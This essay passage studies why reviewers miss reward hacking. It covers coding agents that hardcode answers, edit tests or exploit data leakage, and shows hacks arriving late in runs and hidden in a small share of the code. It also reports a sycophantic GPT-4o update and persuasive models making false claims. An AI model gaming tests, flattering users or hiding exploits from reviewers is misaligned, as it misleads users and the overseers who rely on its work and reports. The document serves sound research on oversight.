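The set also leaves out many of the hardest cases. The engineers rejected about 19 per cent of the transcripts, most often for types of hack that require judgement to identify, such as manipulating the running program or making a solution needlessly complex. The researchers removed examples with high disagreement, and an automatic filter had already screened for detectable hacks. Deshpande and colleagues report that people did well on what remained, including the hacks that require an understanding of what the user wanted. This is partly a result of the filtering. If engineers recognise 81 hacks out of 100 and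 the researchers discard the other 19, the engineers' catch rate on the rest is 100 per cent. Some of the rejected transcripts were probably unrealistic, so the effect of the filtering may be smaller than this, but the human results on TRACE are still likely to be too high.

### Tests and data that the agent never saw

When reading the code isn't enough, a reviewer can run it on tests that the agent never had. Gabor and colleagues studied how well this works by giving coding agents 154 hard contest problems, each in a folder with a test script and a file of test answers. The agents could edit any of these files. The researchers held back 30 per cent of the tests for each problem, up to ten. A program that had copied the visible answers should pass the visible tests and fail some of the hidden ones.

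Across OpenAI's Codex, Anthropic's Claude Code and Google's Gemini CLI, 14 submissions fitted this pattern:

| What the submission turned out to be | Number |
|---|---|
| Reward hack | 7 |
| Heuristic that worked on many inputs but didn't solve the problem | 3 |
| Honest attempt that was too slow | 3 |
| Honest attempt that missed an unusual input | 1 |

Four of the 14 alarms were false, and the hidden tests also missed some cases. Three of Claude Code's heuristic solutions passed every visible and hidden test because the problem's tests covered too few kinds of input. Hidden tests drawn from the same pool as the visible ones have the same gaps. Claude Code also hardcoded answers on three problems with sound tests. On at least two of these, the program failed even the visible tests, so it never triggered the alarm.

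Blatant hacks were rare on the 145 problems with sound tests. Claude Code hardcoded answers in 2.1 per cent of them, Codex in 0.7 per cent and Gemini CLI in none. Claude Code used heuristic solutions, which Gabor and colleagues treat as a grey area, in 20.7 per cent. A reviewer would therefore need to understand the solution to recognise most of that agent's doubtful work. On nine problems whose tests were faulty or rejected valid answers, hardcoding rose to between 22 and 44 per cent, depending on the agent. Most of these agents ran on models from 2025. Anthropic's later reasoning models hacked less than its earlier ones on the same problems, though Gabor and colleagues warn that they may now hack on harder tasks instead.

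Prasad, Anto and colleagues (2026), in *BAITBENCH*, used unseen data in a similar way to expose shortcuts in machine learning. Their agents received tables of numbers and had to predict a target value for each row. In one task every row belonged to an entity, such as a user or a device, and the target was

y = β·x + b + noise

where x is a list of 50 measurements, β a fixed set of weights and b an offset belonging to the entity. The measurements carry no information about b. But the same entities appeared in the training data and the public test, so an agent could simply look up an entity's earlier targets. In the researchers' hidden test all the entities were new, and the lookup was useless.

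The shortcut cuts the public error by about a third, and none of the improvement carries over to a new user or device. The measurements account for about 40 per cent of the target's variance, the offsets for 40 per cent and noise for 20 per cent. An ideal honest model leaves the offset and the noise unexplained, so its typical error is √0.6, or about 0.77 of the target's standard deviation. An agent that averages the entity's four training rows still has the noise in the new row, plus a quarter as much variance from the noise in the average, so its error is about √(0.20 + 0.05), or 0.5.

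Prasad and colleagues ran seven agents on this task and two others, and AI judges classified 57.1 per cent of the runs as reward hacking. A rule in the prompt that warned against leakage lowered the rate by only 6.2 percentage points. In the two tasks with numerical targets, the solutions classified as hacks typically had an error 1.0 higher on the hidden data than on the public test, compared with 0.01 higher for the other solutions. The judges had seen the hidden scores, so this gap doesn't independently confirm their verdicts.

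A reviewer with only the final program would have had much less evidence. Two judges agreed that 681 runs were hacks. In 409 of them, at least one judge considered the exploit directly visible in the code, and the lines the judges cited made up a median of 8.7 per cent of the program. In the other 272 runs, neither judge considered it directly visible. For example, one task's training data contained near-copies of the test rows. Predicting each value from the most similar training row is a textbook method, so a program that does this looks legitimate to anyone who hasn't examined the data.

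The labels in the remaining task were random, so there was no pattern to learn. In all 41 runs that both judges called hacks, the evidence was in what the agent did during the run rather than in its final code. For instance, an agent can test many solutions against the public score and submit the one that scores highest by chance. Prasad and colleagues caution that these figures show where AI judges found evidence, not how likely a person is to notice it.

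In their notes on 59 per cent of the agreed hacks, the agents named the specific shortcut or questioned whether their method was valid. But in 43 per cent, they named the shortcut and presented it as a successful technique. A reviewer who knows about leakage would be alarmed by a note saying that averaging each user's past values had worked very well, but one less familiar with the problem might take it as a good result.

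### AI judges on short programs and long transcripts

Software teams also use AI models to look for hacks, and the models' accuracy varies a lot with what they have to read. On the 145 contest problems with sound tests, Gabor and colleagues gave GPT-5 the problem and the final program from Codex or Claude Code. GPT-5 raised one false alarm and missed no known hack. That is a good result, but the whole comparison, including the problems with faulty tests, had only 12 known reward hacks. People reviewed the submissions flagged by any automatic check but only a sample of the rest, so a hack that got past every check would probably have counted as honest. Gabor and colleagues also expect larger codebases to be harder to judge, and cite earlier work in which AI judges did substantially worse on SWE-bench than on contest problems.

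On TRACE, the best model was GPT-5.2. It scored 45 per cent when it read one transcript at a time and 63 per cent when it compared several, in groups of up to ten. These are F1 scores rather than catch rates. For hacked transcripts,

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

where P is the share of flagged transcripts that really contain a hack and R is the catch rate. The benchmark averages this with the equivalent score for honest transcripts. On a set split about evenly between the two, flipping a coin would score about 50 per cent, so 45 per cent is a very poor result.

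The score also doesn't show how models differ in their errors. Claude Opus 4.5 raised no false alarms on single transcripts but missed most of the hacks, and its score rose by 34 points when it could compare ten transcripts. Comparison may help because a strange way of passing a test stands out more beside normal work. People who review one change at a time don't get that benefit, although an experienced reviewer can compare the change with hundreds of earlier ones from memory.

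Deshpande and colleagues found that the models were fairly good at recognising mechanical hacks, such as edited tests, but much worse at recognising hacks that subverted the purpose of a task. The models often cleared an agent because the user in the transcript had accepted its work, or because the agent had admitted that its code was inefficient, though neither fact shows that the agent did the job.

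A complete transcript can still lack the evidence needed to judge whether an agent hacked. It shows what the agent tried, but it may not show which files reached the grader or whether the attempt affected the score. Zheng and colleagues gave an AI model the task, transcript and final result of various runs, and asked whether the agent had hacked. The model was right only 36 per cent of the time, which is worse than random guessing. It missed 65 per cent of the hacked runs and wrongly flagged 62.5 per cent of the honest ones.

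The researchers' own system, BenchShield, also uses records from the machines that run and grade the task. It reached a verdict on 126 of 144 runs and was right in 96 per cent of those. Counting the other 18 runs as failures would lower the figure to 84 per cent. The two detectors were tested on different sets of runs, so the size of the gap is uncertain, but the machine records evidently contain a lot that the transcript lacks. The study did not ask people to judge from transcripts alone. The human annotators who supplied the correct labels could also consult the grader's code and records.

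Reading only part of a run is also risky, because hacks often come late. Zheng and colleagues examined 456 runs drawn from more than 31,000 public ones and found hacking in 314 (69 per cent). They chose these runs for study, so that figure doesn't estimate how common hacking is. The median first attempt came 60 per cent of the way through a run, and the median first success at 76 per cent. A reviewer who reads the opening and then skips to the result will often see honest work followed by a good score.

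People and AI judges can also disagree about what counts as reward hacking. Prasad and colleagues compared their judges with 31 human labels, deliberately concentrated on difficult cases. When unclear cases were excluded, each judge matched the human label in 19 of 25. Without an agreed answer on such cases, even a careful reviewer's catch rate would depend on whose labels were used.

### Forty-five times as much code

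Reviewers can catch reward hacking only if they have time to read the code. *Claude escribió más del 90% del código de Anthropic en septiembre* (Montoro, 2026) reports figures from the prospectus Anthropic filed in October 2026 before its stock-market listing. Claude wrote more than 90 per cent of the company's code contributions in September, and each engineer contributed more than 45 times as much code per day as in 2024.

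If an engineer spends the same number of hours a day reviewing 45 times as many lines, each line gets 1/45 of the time it used to. A change that would have had an hour's review in 2024 would now get 80 seconds, and the 15 minutes that correspond to a medium-difficulty hack on TRACE's scale would shrink to 20 seconds.

Reviewers could keep to their old pace and read only one change in 45. If they picked those changes at random and caught 70 per cent of the hacks in them, they would catch about 1.6 per cent of all hacks. They would catch more by concentrating on risky changes, if they could identify them.

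Engineers probably spend more hours on review now, since writing less code leaves them more time to read it. Suppose an engineer spent one hour of an eight-hour day on review in 2024 and now spends all eight. Each line would still get only 8/45 of its former time, about 18 per cent, so a review that took 15 minutes would now get 2 minutes 40 seconds. AI critics can do some of the reading, but people then have to decide how much to trust them.

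Anthropic doesn't say what counts as a contribution, so the multiple is hard to interpret. Some of the extra code may be tests, generated files or experiments that nobody intends to keep, and a reviewer can reasonably spend less time on those. But skimming is safe only when the reviewer knows which lines matter. In the hacked programs that Prasad and colleagues studied, the lines that revealed the exploit usually made up less than a tenth of the code.

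## Why do flawed arguments and long texts win approval?

Readers can't test an argument or a long report by running it, as they could a program, so they have to check its claims, and most have time to check only a few. They judge the rest by features they can assess quickly, such as how long the text is, how confident it sounds, whether it matches their own views and how many facts it contains. In human writing these features are some evidence of quality, because someone who knows a subject can usually write more about it, and more confidently, than someone who doesn't. A language model trained on approval can learn to produce the same features without the knowledge.

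### Length and confidence

Much of what RLHF appeared to achieve in early experiments came from longer answers. In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) trained a 7-billion-parameter model on three sets of preferences, covering general questions, technical questions and dialogue. Answers grew longer in all three, rising from 100 tokens to 230 on general questions. To separate the effect of length from other changes, the researchers sorted the answers into bands 20 tokens wide and measured how much the reward rose within each band. That rise made up 2 per cent of the total gain on general questions, 27 per cent on dialogue and 53 per cent on technical questions, and the rest of the gain came from longer answers.

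They also replaced the reward model with a formula that ignores everything except length:

R = 1 − |n/L − 1|

where n is the number of tokens in the answer and L is a target somewhat above the starting model's usual length. On general questions, a model trained on this formula beat the starting model in 56 per cent of comparisons, against 58 per cent for ordinary RLHF. In dialogue the figures were 64 and 63 per cent. The judges were language models imitating human raters, and they may favour length themselves, so these results are better evidence about rewards than about people.

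The reward model for general questions had apparently learned little except to favour longer answers. When Singhal and colleagues balanced its training data so that long answers were preferred no more often than short ones, its accuracy at picking the preferred answer fell from 61.5 to 52.6 per cent, close to chance. Another change to the data halved the correlation between reward and length without reducing accuracy, so developers can at least reduce the bias.

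Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, tested how a confident tone affects people's ability to spot errors. They gave language models a hidden instruction to write either authoritatively or cautiously, and asked crowdworkers to mark the errors in the answers. They also checked 300 examples of each type of error themselves, more carefully. The crowdworkers missed many factual errors, and missed more in assertive answers. They thought the cautious answers had more factual errors than ordinary ones, but the researchers found fewer, partly because the cautious answers were shorter.

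Assertiveness also had a correlation of 0.68 with overall quality ratings. Good answers may simply sound more assertive, which could explain the correlation but not why people overlooked errors that the researchers found. The researchers knew what they were testing for, so their error count isn't fully independent.

More recent work found that AI text also makes readers surer of their own judgement. In one experiment in *Large Language Models are overconfident and amplify human bias* (2025), seeing a model's answers raised people's accuracy by 5.6 to 7 percentage points, but raised their confidence by far more than the gain in accuracy justified. When the model was only 80 to 90 per cent confident, its answers made people more overconfident without improving their accuracy.

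Explanations had a similar effect in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026), where 28 people tried to predict how GPT-4 would answer follow-up questions. After they read the model's explanations, their average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 out of 5, but their accuracy went only from 61.4 to 63.4 per cent, which could be due to chance. A reviewer's feeling that they understand an AI's reasoning is therefore weak evidence that they do.

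### Agreement, and the GPT-4o update

People also give higher ratings to a model that takes their side. Researchers call excessive agreement or flattery sycophancy. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) measured its effects in two experiments with 1,604 people. In the first, participants imagined being in a dispute where online readers had blamed the person in their position. They then read an AI reply that either defended that person or agreed with the readers. In the second, participants discussed a conflict from their own lives with a sycophantic or a non-sycophantic model.

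In both experiments, participants rated the sycophantic replies about 9 per cent higher in quality and trusted the model more. They also became more convinced that they were right and less willing to apologise or make amends. In the live conversations, the sycophantic model raised people's ratings of how right they were by 25 per cent and lowered their willingness to repair the relationship by 10 per cent. The first experiment is clearer evidence of worse judgement, because the second used real conflicts in which no outsider had established who was at fault.

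Cheng and colleagues point out that sycophancy is hard to recognise in a single reply to a personal question, because such questions have no agreed correct answer. It is easier to see across many replies. The researchers gave 11 models 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum whose members had voted that the writer was in the wrong, and on average the models took the writer's side in 51 per cent of them.

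The best-known case of sycophancy in a released product is an April 2025 update to GPT-4o, one of the models behind ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company trains its models on several reward signals at once, for things like correctness, safety and whether users like the replies. For this update, it added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI's early assessment was that this and other changes, each of which had looked helpful alone, together weakened the main reward signal that had kept sycophancy in check.

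A simple weighted sum shows how that can happen. Suppose flattery gains g points on the user-feedback signal and loses c points on the main one. Training then favours flattery whenever

w_user · g > w_main · c

where the two w's are the weights on the signals. Without the new signal the left side is zero, so flattery never pays. With it, flattery pays if users like it enough, even though the main signal still counts against it. OpenAI has not published its weights, so nobody outside can check how close the balance was.

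Before release, OpenAI's automatic evaluations of the new model generally looked good, and the small share of users who got it in an A/B test seemed to like it. Some expert testers reported that its behaviour "felt" slightly off, but they were more concerned about its tone and style than about sycophancy, which none of OpenAI's launch tests measured. OpenAI weighed the testers' unease against the favourable results and decided to launch the model.

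OpenAI began the release on Thursday 24 April and finished it the next day. By Sunday, it could see that something was wrong. The model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions late that night. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

Users' clicks didn't reveal the problem because users rate one reply at a time. A user who is told that a business plan is excellent can't tell whether the model would have praised a terrible plan just as warmly. To find out, someone has to compare its replies to good and bad plans, or ask it about the same quarrel from both sides. Similarly, a user couldn't tell from a single image that the image generator drew nearly the same judge for everyone.

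Testers who had spent considerable time with the model felt uneasy about it. Their unease was the best warning OpenAI had, but they couldn't quantify it. OpenAI has called the decision to launch "the wrong call" and said it would block future releases on such grounds even when A/B tests look good. Its account includes no figures for the A/B test or for how many replies were sycophantic, so we can't calculate a catch rate from this case.

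### Many claims, some of them false

Facts and figures also persuade people, even when they are false. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments in which 76,977 adults in the UK discussed politics with one of 19 language models. Each person rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100 before and after talking with a model that was trying to persuade them. The conversations averaged nine minutes and covered 707 issues. The researchers measured persuasion as the difference in final agreement between these people and a control group that had no persuasive conversation.

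The models used one of eight strategies. Telling them to supply facts and evidence worked best, shifting opinion by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for simply telling them to be persuasive. Appealing to the listener's moral values worked less well than the simple instruction. Across strategies, each extra checkable claim in a conversation was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion.

They then had a language model with web search rate the accuracy of 466,769 claims. On a sample, its ratings correlated at 0.84 with those of professional fact-checkers. Of all the claims, 81 per cent counted as accurate, but the most persuasive instruction, which was to use facts and evidence, made some models much less reliable. The March 2025 version of GPT-4o made accurate claims 62 per cent of the time under that instruction and 78 per cent otherwise.

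The researchers also trained models to persuade, using two methods. In the first, a Llama model (an open model from Meta) wrote at least 12 replies at every turn, and the system sent the one that a reward model predicted would shift the listener's opinion most (best-of-n sampling). The reward model had learned to make these predictions from 56,283 conversations. In the second, they trained the same Llama models to imitate about 9,000 highly persuasive conversations.

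| Method | Change in persuasion | Change in share of accurate claims |
|---|---|---|
| Reward model chooses each reply | +2.32 points | −2.22 points |
| Imitation of persuasive conversations | +0.26 points (could be chance) | +4.89 points |

Training for persuasion therefore lowered accuracy when it worked, but only slightly. The drop was much larger between two versions of GPT-4o. The March 2025 version was 3.5 points more persuasive than the August 2024 version, and the share of its claims that were accurate was 12.5 points lower. OpenAI hasn't disclosed everything it changed between them, so this is weaker evidence about the effects of training for persuasion.

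The false claims themselves don't seem to persuade people. When Hackenburg and colleagues told the largest Llama model to use made-up information, it made more inaccurate claims but became no more persuasive. Across all their experiments, the number of inaccurate claims had no clear persuasive benefit once they accounted for the total number of claims. A model rewarded for agreement can therefore learn to make a great many claims without having to learn to lie. If readers don't penalise the false ones, the reward won't discourage the model from making them.

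Strictly speaking, these models were not reward hacking, because the researchers wanted persuasion and got it. The same behaviour would be reward hacking if it came from a developer who wanted sound arguments but rewarded the model when readers agreed, and such training could produce it.

In the most persuasive set-ups, the models made 22.1 checkable claims per conversation, of which 29.7 per cent were inaccurate. The averages across all set-ups were 5.6 claims and 16 per cent. That works out at about 6.6 false claims per conversation instead of 0.9. Suppose a reader picks three claims at random from a text with 22, of which 7 are false, and checks them reliably. The chance of finding at least one false claim is

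1 − (15/22 × 14/21 × 13/20) ≈ 0.70

So a short spot check will often reveal that the text is unreliable. But on average it will find only one of the seven false claims, and a reader who corrects only that one will still accept six false claims.

Most listeners don't seem to notice false claims during the conversation. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared newer models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, with human persuaders in 18,978 conversations. The AI shifted opinion by 4.6 points more than elite competitive debaters, who had chosen the issues and spent about eight paid hours researching them. Afterwards, listeners rated whether their partner had "lied or made things up". These ratings were almost unrelated to the share of the partner's claims that were inaccurate (correlation 0.05). Listeners' sense of having learned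 a lot was as strongly associated with false claims as with true ones.

The AI's advantage depended on how much it wrote and how fast. It averaged 294 words per message with almost no delay, while the debaters averaged 54 words in about 95 seconds. The researchers then limited the AI to human message length and speed and gave the debaters a tool for practising against it. The limited AI made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37 and was no more persuasive than the coached debaters.

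The number of claims can't be the whole explanation. By the researchers' figures, coaching raised the debaters from about three claims per conversation to between four and five, and they matched the limited AI while making well under half as many claims as it did. They may have chosen better claims, or the length and speed of the AI's messages may matter in themselves. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that long, rapid messages may give people less chance to think of objections.

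Most of the persuasion wore off. Among people who answered again after a median of ten months, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. That decline is little help to a developer who trains on opinions collected at the end of the conversation. A determined checker could also do better than the experiment suggests, because its participants were giving their views on a political issue, not looking for mistakes.

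### What readers do catch

People easily spot crude failures in text. Hosking and colleagues sometimes showed their crowdworkers an answer the model had written for a different request, and the crowdworkers correctly rated it below the other answer on the screen more than 97 per cent of the time. They also agreed closely on whether an answer refused the request (0.94, where 1 is perfect agreement), but less on whether it contained factual errors (0.64).

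An assertive tone made no significant difference to how often readers reported contradictions, irrelevant material or bad formatting. Readers can find these faults by rereading the answer or checking it against the request, but to find a factual error, they need to know the fact or look it up.

Crude rewards can also produce text that nobody would approve, like the unreadable summaries that scored well on ROUGE. In the length experiment by Singhal and colleagues, removing the KL penalty made the dialogue answers even longer, but their win rate fell from 64 to 51 per cent. The researchers suspect that the penalty had prevented repetitive, degenerate text. If so, rewarding length won approval only while the penalty kept the answers readable.

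Readers also do much better with time and sources, as they did on the QuALITY passages without a time limit. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) describes a small study in which 16 people answered factual questions with ChatGPT's help. In the first round, ChatGPT started with a wrong answer 13 times, and people accepted the error 9 times. It gave sources in only 17 of the 48 tasks. In the second round, participants saw examples of follow-up requests, and more of them asked for sources.

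Over both rounds, participants who checked sources rejected a wrong answer and found the right one 7 times, and ended up agreeing with a wrong answer 4 times. This suggests they caught about two-thirds of the errors, though the numbers are tiny and people who check sources may already be more careful. One question asked how many grains of rice would lie on the last square of a Go board if each square held twice as many as the one before. ChatGPT used the wrong board size in its calculation. The participant first accepted the answer, then checked the sources and corrected the mistake.

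Asking an AI for sources is more useful than asking it for more explanation. In a later, larger experiment, explanations made people more likely to accept the AI's answer, whether it was right or wrong.

### When experts cannot rank the work

Readers can't always settle whether a text is good by checking a source. In *Skill-Augmented AI Agents for Medical Research Analysis*, Yao, Sun and colleagues (2026) asked six AI models to plan a study that would use public data on gene activity to predict which lung cancer patients respond to immunotherapy. They collected 21 plans, 12 of them from agents with access to a package of research instructions and tools. Two experts scored every plan from 1 to 7 without knowing where it came from.

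Plans made with the package averaged 5.50, and the others averaged 5.11. But the two experts' scores for the same plan differed by 0.67 on average, which is more than the 0.39-point gap between the two groups of plans.

The researchers measured agreement with the intraclass correlation, which estimates

variance between plans / (variance between plans + variance from the experts)

A value of 1 means the experts give identical scores, and a value near 0 means one expert's scores don't help predict the other's. The estimate was −0.15. The true ratio can't be negative, but an estimate from a small sample can be when scores differ more between experts than between plans.

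The experts may still have been competent. Two-thirds of a point is a modest disagreement on a seven-point scale, and if the plans were about equally good, the experts had little basis for ranking them. Nobody carried the plans out, so we can't tell which expert judged better. The researchers also work for the company behind the package, although the result they reported was inconclusive.

More reviewers can help when their disagreements are random. If one reviewer's scores have reliability ρ, the average of k reviewers has reliability

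kρ / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

Yao and colleagues also used reviewers who knew biomedicine but were not specialists, and estimated ρ at 0.11 for their quality scores. Reaching 0.8 would require averaging scores from 33 reviewers per plan. A reward model trained on one or two scores per plan would fit mostly noise, along with any preferences the reviewers shared.

Tastes that reviewers share are the harder problem, because averaging scores doesn't remove them. For one model, Kimi K2.6, access to the package raised the non-specialists' quality score by 1.68 points but left the experts' overall score unchanged. Yao and colleagues suggest that the package may have made the plans more readable and better organised without resolving the experts' concerns about method. The comparison covers three plans, so it is only weak evidence that presentation can win over reviewers who can't assess the substance.

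### Papers that their authors may not understand

Mathematical proofs take experts a long time to check, even though a proof is either valid or not. Reviewers have traditionally been able to assume that whoever wrote a plausible proof understood it. STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, has changed its rules for 2027 because that assumption no longer holds. In *Explaining the New Policies*, the organisers write that AI has made it significantly easier to produce papers on important open problems without understanding the problem or the field. They expect more mediocre papers, and talks by authors who can't answer basic questions about their own results.

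STOC's *Call for Papers* presents the new rules as experiments. Each author may appear on at most five submissions, reviewers can see authors' names, and every paper is public. Authors and reviewers may use AI but must disclose substantial use. An author must also explain the problem, the main ideas of the proof and the difficulties it overcomes in a 20- to 30-minute video. According to STOC's *Author Video Instructions*, AI may help with the slides, but a human author must give the talk on camera. Reviewers don't have to watch the video, but they may reject a paper solely because the talk is poor.

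A video tests whether the author understands the paper, which is related to whether the proof is correct but doesn't establish it. An excellent speaker can present a proof with a false step, and an author who explains a result badly may have a correct proof from an AI system. The committee still mainly judges the paper. The video can help with this because a reviewer who has heard the key idea knows which steps to read most closely. A formal proof checker could establish that the proof is valid, but not that the result matters.

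The rules were also meant to limit the number of submissions. The two previous conferences each had about 800, and the committee expected 1,200 to 1,600 this time, or more without new limits. STOC's public list has 1,665. With three reviews per paper, that would be about 50 reviews for each of the committee's 99 members, though outside reviewers share the work. At 20 minutes each, the videos would take 555 hours to watch.

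## What makes one kind of output easier to judge than another?

People judge an output well when they can take it in at once, know what it should look like and can see the flaw in the output itself. Most pictures meet these conditions. Some texts do too, which is why readers immediately reject a garbled summary. Pictures that don't meet them can fool people as thoroughly as faulty code does.

### A glance against a quarter of an hour

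People can recognise a picture in a fraction of a second. In *Detecting meaning in RSVP at 13 ms per picture*, Potter, Wyble and colleagues (2013) flashed six or twelve photographs in a row and asked whether a named scene, such as a smiling couple, had been among them. People did better than chance even at 13 milliseconds per photograph, and even when they learned the name only afterwards. Maguire and Howe (2016) dispute this result in *Failure to detect meaning in RSVP at 27 ms per picture*. The exact limit matters little here, because earlier experiments had found that people can spot a named scene in such a series at 125 milliseconds per picture, which is still far less time than it takes to read a paragraph.

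People who glimpse an image get the gist but miss much of the detail. After Potter's viewers said they had seen a named scene, they were shown two photographs that both fitted the name and asked which one they had seen. They chose correctly 73 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. The gist is enough to reject an image of pure noise, but not to notice that a picture has eight turtles instead of six.

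Reading is much slower. Brysbaert (2019), in *How many words do we read per minute?*, pooled 190 studies and estimated that adults silently read English at 238 words a minute for non-fiction and 260 for fiction. The passages in QuALITY, the reading test that Wen and colleagues used, average about 5,000 tokens, or about 3,750 words by the conversion that Pang, Parrish and colleagues (2021) give for these texts in *QuALITY*.

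3,750 / 238 ≈ 16 minutes

A judge with three minutes can read about 714 words, or 19 per cent of the passage. Most of the passages are fiction, which people read faster, but that raises the share only to 21 per cent. Reading even that much leaves no time for the model's argument.

Readers can tell some things about a text at a glance. *Web pages* points out that a visitor who quickly recognises a page as a blog can leave it without reading a word. A glance is less reliable for judging a report by a model trained to win approval, because the model can easily produce a professional layout without sound content.

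People can check images quickly, but that speed doesn't explain why they sometimes misjudge them. Studying CycleGAN's street map for an hour would not have revealed the photograph hidden in it. Yet some hacks in code are obvious in a second, such as a test replaced with "assert True".

### Knowing what normal looks like

A glance is useful only to someone who knows what to expect. According to *Comparable prediction of breast cancer risk from a glimpse*, radiologists can tell abnormal medical images from normal ones better than chance after seeing them for a quarter to half a second. After the same glimpse, a layperson may recognize a mammogram but be unable to tell whether it is abnormal.

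Nearly everybody is an expert at recognising human movement. *Four-Day-Old Human Neonates Look Longer at Non-Biological Motions of a Single Point-of-Light* describes a classic experiment in which Johansson filmed actors with small lights attached to their joints, so that only a dozen moving dots were visible. Viewers saw a person walking, dancing or cycling, but recognised nothing in a single still frame. Recognising a walk takes only about 200 milliseconds, which helps explain why one- or two-second clips were enough to teach a robot a backflip.

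People notice some motion errors more easily than others, though. Reitsma and Pollard (2003), in *Perceptual Metrics for Character Animation*, added errors to animated human jumps and found that viewers noticed errors in horizontal speed more easily than errors in vertical speed, and added acceleration more easily than added deceleration. Reitsma, Andrews and Pollard (2008), in *Effect of Character Animacy and Preparatory Motion on Perceptual Magnitude of Errors*, put identical motions on three types of character and found that viewers were more sensitive to some errors when the character looked more human. Skill at spotting errors in a walking humanoid may therefore help less with a robot arm, and not at all with an unfamiliar video game. Short clips of Qbert confused the people judging them, even though everything was visible on the screen.

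Readers can also get better at judging text with practice. In *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks are accurate and robust detectors...*, Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025) asked people to label 300 articles as human or AI writing. The majority vote of five people who often used language models for writing was wrong about only one article. They relied heavily on particular words, but also noticed subtler patterns. However, they were identifying who wrote the text, and a model's honest and hacked reports would probably contain the same characteristic words. A reader needs practice with the subject to sense that a claim is false.

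### Evidence close by and far apart

Some visual flaws, such as a bent tennis racket, look wrong by themselves. Others appear only when a viewer compares two parts of a picture, such as a shadow and the object that should cast it. Kamali and colleagues list mismatched shadows as a common error in generated photographs. The comparison is quick because both parts are in view.

In a long text, the two parts may be pages apart. Pang and colleagues asked readers with no time limit how much of the passage they needed to answer each question. For the harder half of the questions, 81 per cent of the ratings were "a long paragraph or two" or more, and 26 per cent were at least a third of the passage. These percentages are rough because the readers often disagreed. A separate group had 40 seconds to skim or search each passage and 5 more to answer, and most of them got the harder questions wrong. Without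 a time limit, the majority answer of three readers was right for 93.5 per cent of all questions.

A false answer is harder to catch when the evidence against it is spread across distant paragraphs. A judge who reads a random fifth of the passage has a 1 in 5 chance of reading any given paragraph, but only about a 1 in 25 chance of reading both of two paragraphs that are far apart. Searching for key words improves these odds when the judge knows what to search for. It works for checking a suspicious quotation, but less well for finding a passage that the model left out.

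Code is harder to judge when its logic is spread out. In the experiment by Wen and colleagues, evaluators could find a mistake in a short, separate function, but they had to rely on tests when the trained model spread the logic across nested loops. Images are also harder to judge when a flaw, such as a loss of diversity, shows only across a set of pictures.

### Evidence that the output doesn't contain

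In some tasks, the reviewer can see whether the output meets the goal. If a robot appears to do a backflip when viewed from every side, it has done one. In other tasks, success depends on things the reviewer can't see yet. A program has to work on inputs that nobody has tried, and advice about what to buy has to turn out well after the purchase. The reviewer sees only signs of success in these tasks, and a model can learn to produce those signs without achieving the goal.

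This cause affects more kinds of output than any other. It applies to the robot that blocked the camera's view, the agent that downloaded the answers to its billing task and the shopping assistants whose ratings fell sharply once customers knew what they had bought. In each case, people needed different evidence, such as a second camera angle, a record of the agent's actions or a few weeks with the product. More time with the same evidence would have helped little.

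### Failures that look normal

Even when the evidence is in plain view, people miss a flaw more often if it resembles what they expected to see. *Don't blink* (Kates, Perche and colleagues, 2021) tested this with text. It gave 90 doctors four written radiology reports each, with three minutes per report, and asked them to describe any abnormalities. One report contained a sentence that didn't belong. For 44 doctors, it was a line from the television series *Doctor Who*, "Don't blink, don't even blink, blink and you're dead." For the other 46, it was a routine finding from an eye examination, which is out of place in a report on a body scan.

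Of the doctors who got the television quotation, 75 per cent noticed it, compared with 22 per cent of those who got the eye examination. The reports, the time limit and the position of the sentence were the same, so the difference came from how ordinary the sentence sounded. Both figures may be too low, because some doctors may have noticed the inserted sentence without writing anything down. In a pilot test, colleagues who were asked to look for the inserted text found it readily.

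People also lose their advantage with images once the obvious defects are gone. In *We are not able to identify AI-generated images*, Pavão (2025) asked 165 people to separate real photographs from carefully chosen generated ones. They were right 54 per cent of the time, took 7.3 seconds per picture on average and barely improved with repeated attempts. Like the earlier quiz, this one doesn't measure how often people catch reward hacks.

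How easily people catch a model's errors depends on how it fails. An over-optimised image generator often produces broken objects or lurid colours. A language model can give a wrong answer in fluent English, and the trained models in the experiment by Wen and colleagues had even stopped contradicting themselves. If image generators learn to fail without obvious flaws, their errors will be much harder to see.

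### Looking straight at it

People can also miss something large and strange when they are busy with another task, which psychologists call inattentional blindness. *The invisible 800-pound gorilla* describes the best-known experiment, in which people counted the passes in a basketball video and many didn't notice a person in a gorilla suit walk through the scene.

Experts also miss things they aren't looking for. *Error and discrepancy in radiology* describes an experiment in which 24 experienced radiologists searched chest scans for small lumps. The researchers had inserted a picture of a gorilla 48 times the size of an average lump. Twenty radiologists didn't report it, though eye tracking showed that 12 of those 20 had looked directly at it. *Does Expertise Reduce Rates of Inattentional Blindness?* (Ekelund, Fernsund and colleagues, 2022) combined 14 studies with 1,153 participants. On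 average, 62 per cent of novices and 56 per cent of experts missed the unexpected object, a gap that could be due to chance.

A person checking whether a robot opened the right drawer might not notice it knock over a cup, because their attention is on the drawer. This is less of a concern for someone whose job is to look for anything odd.

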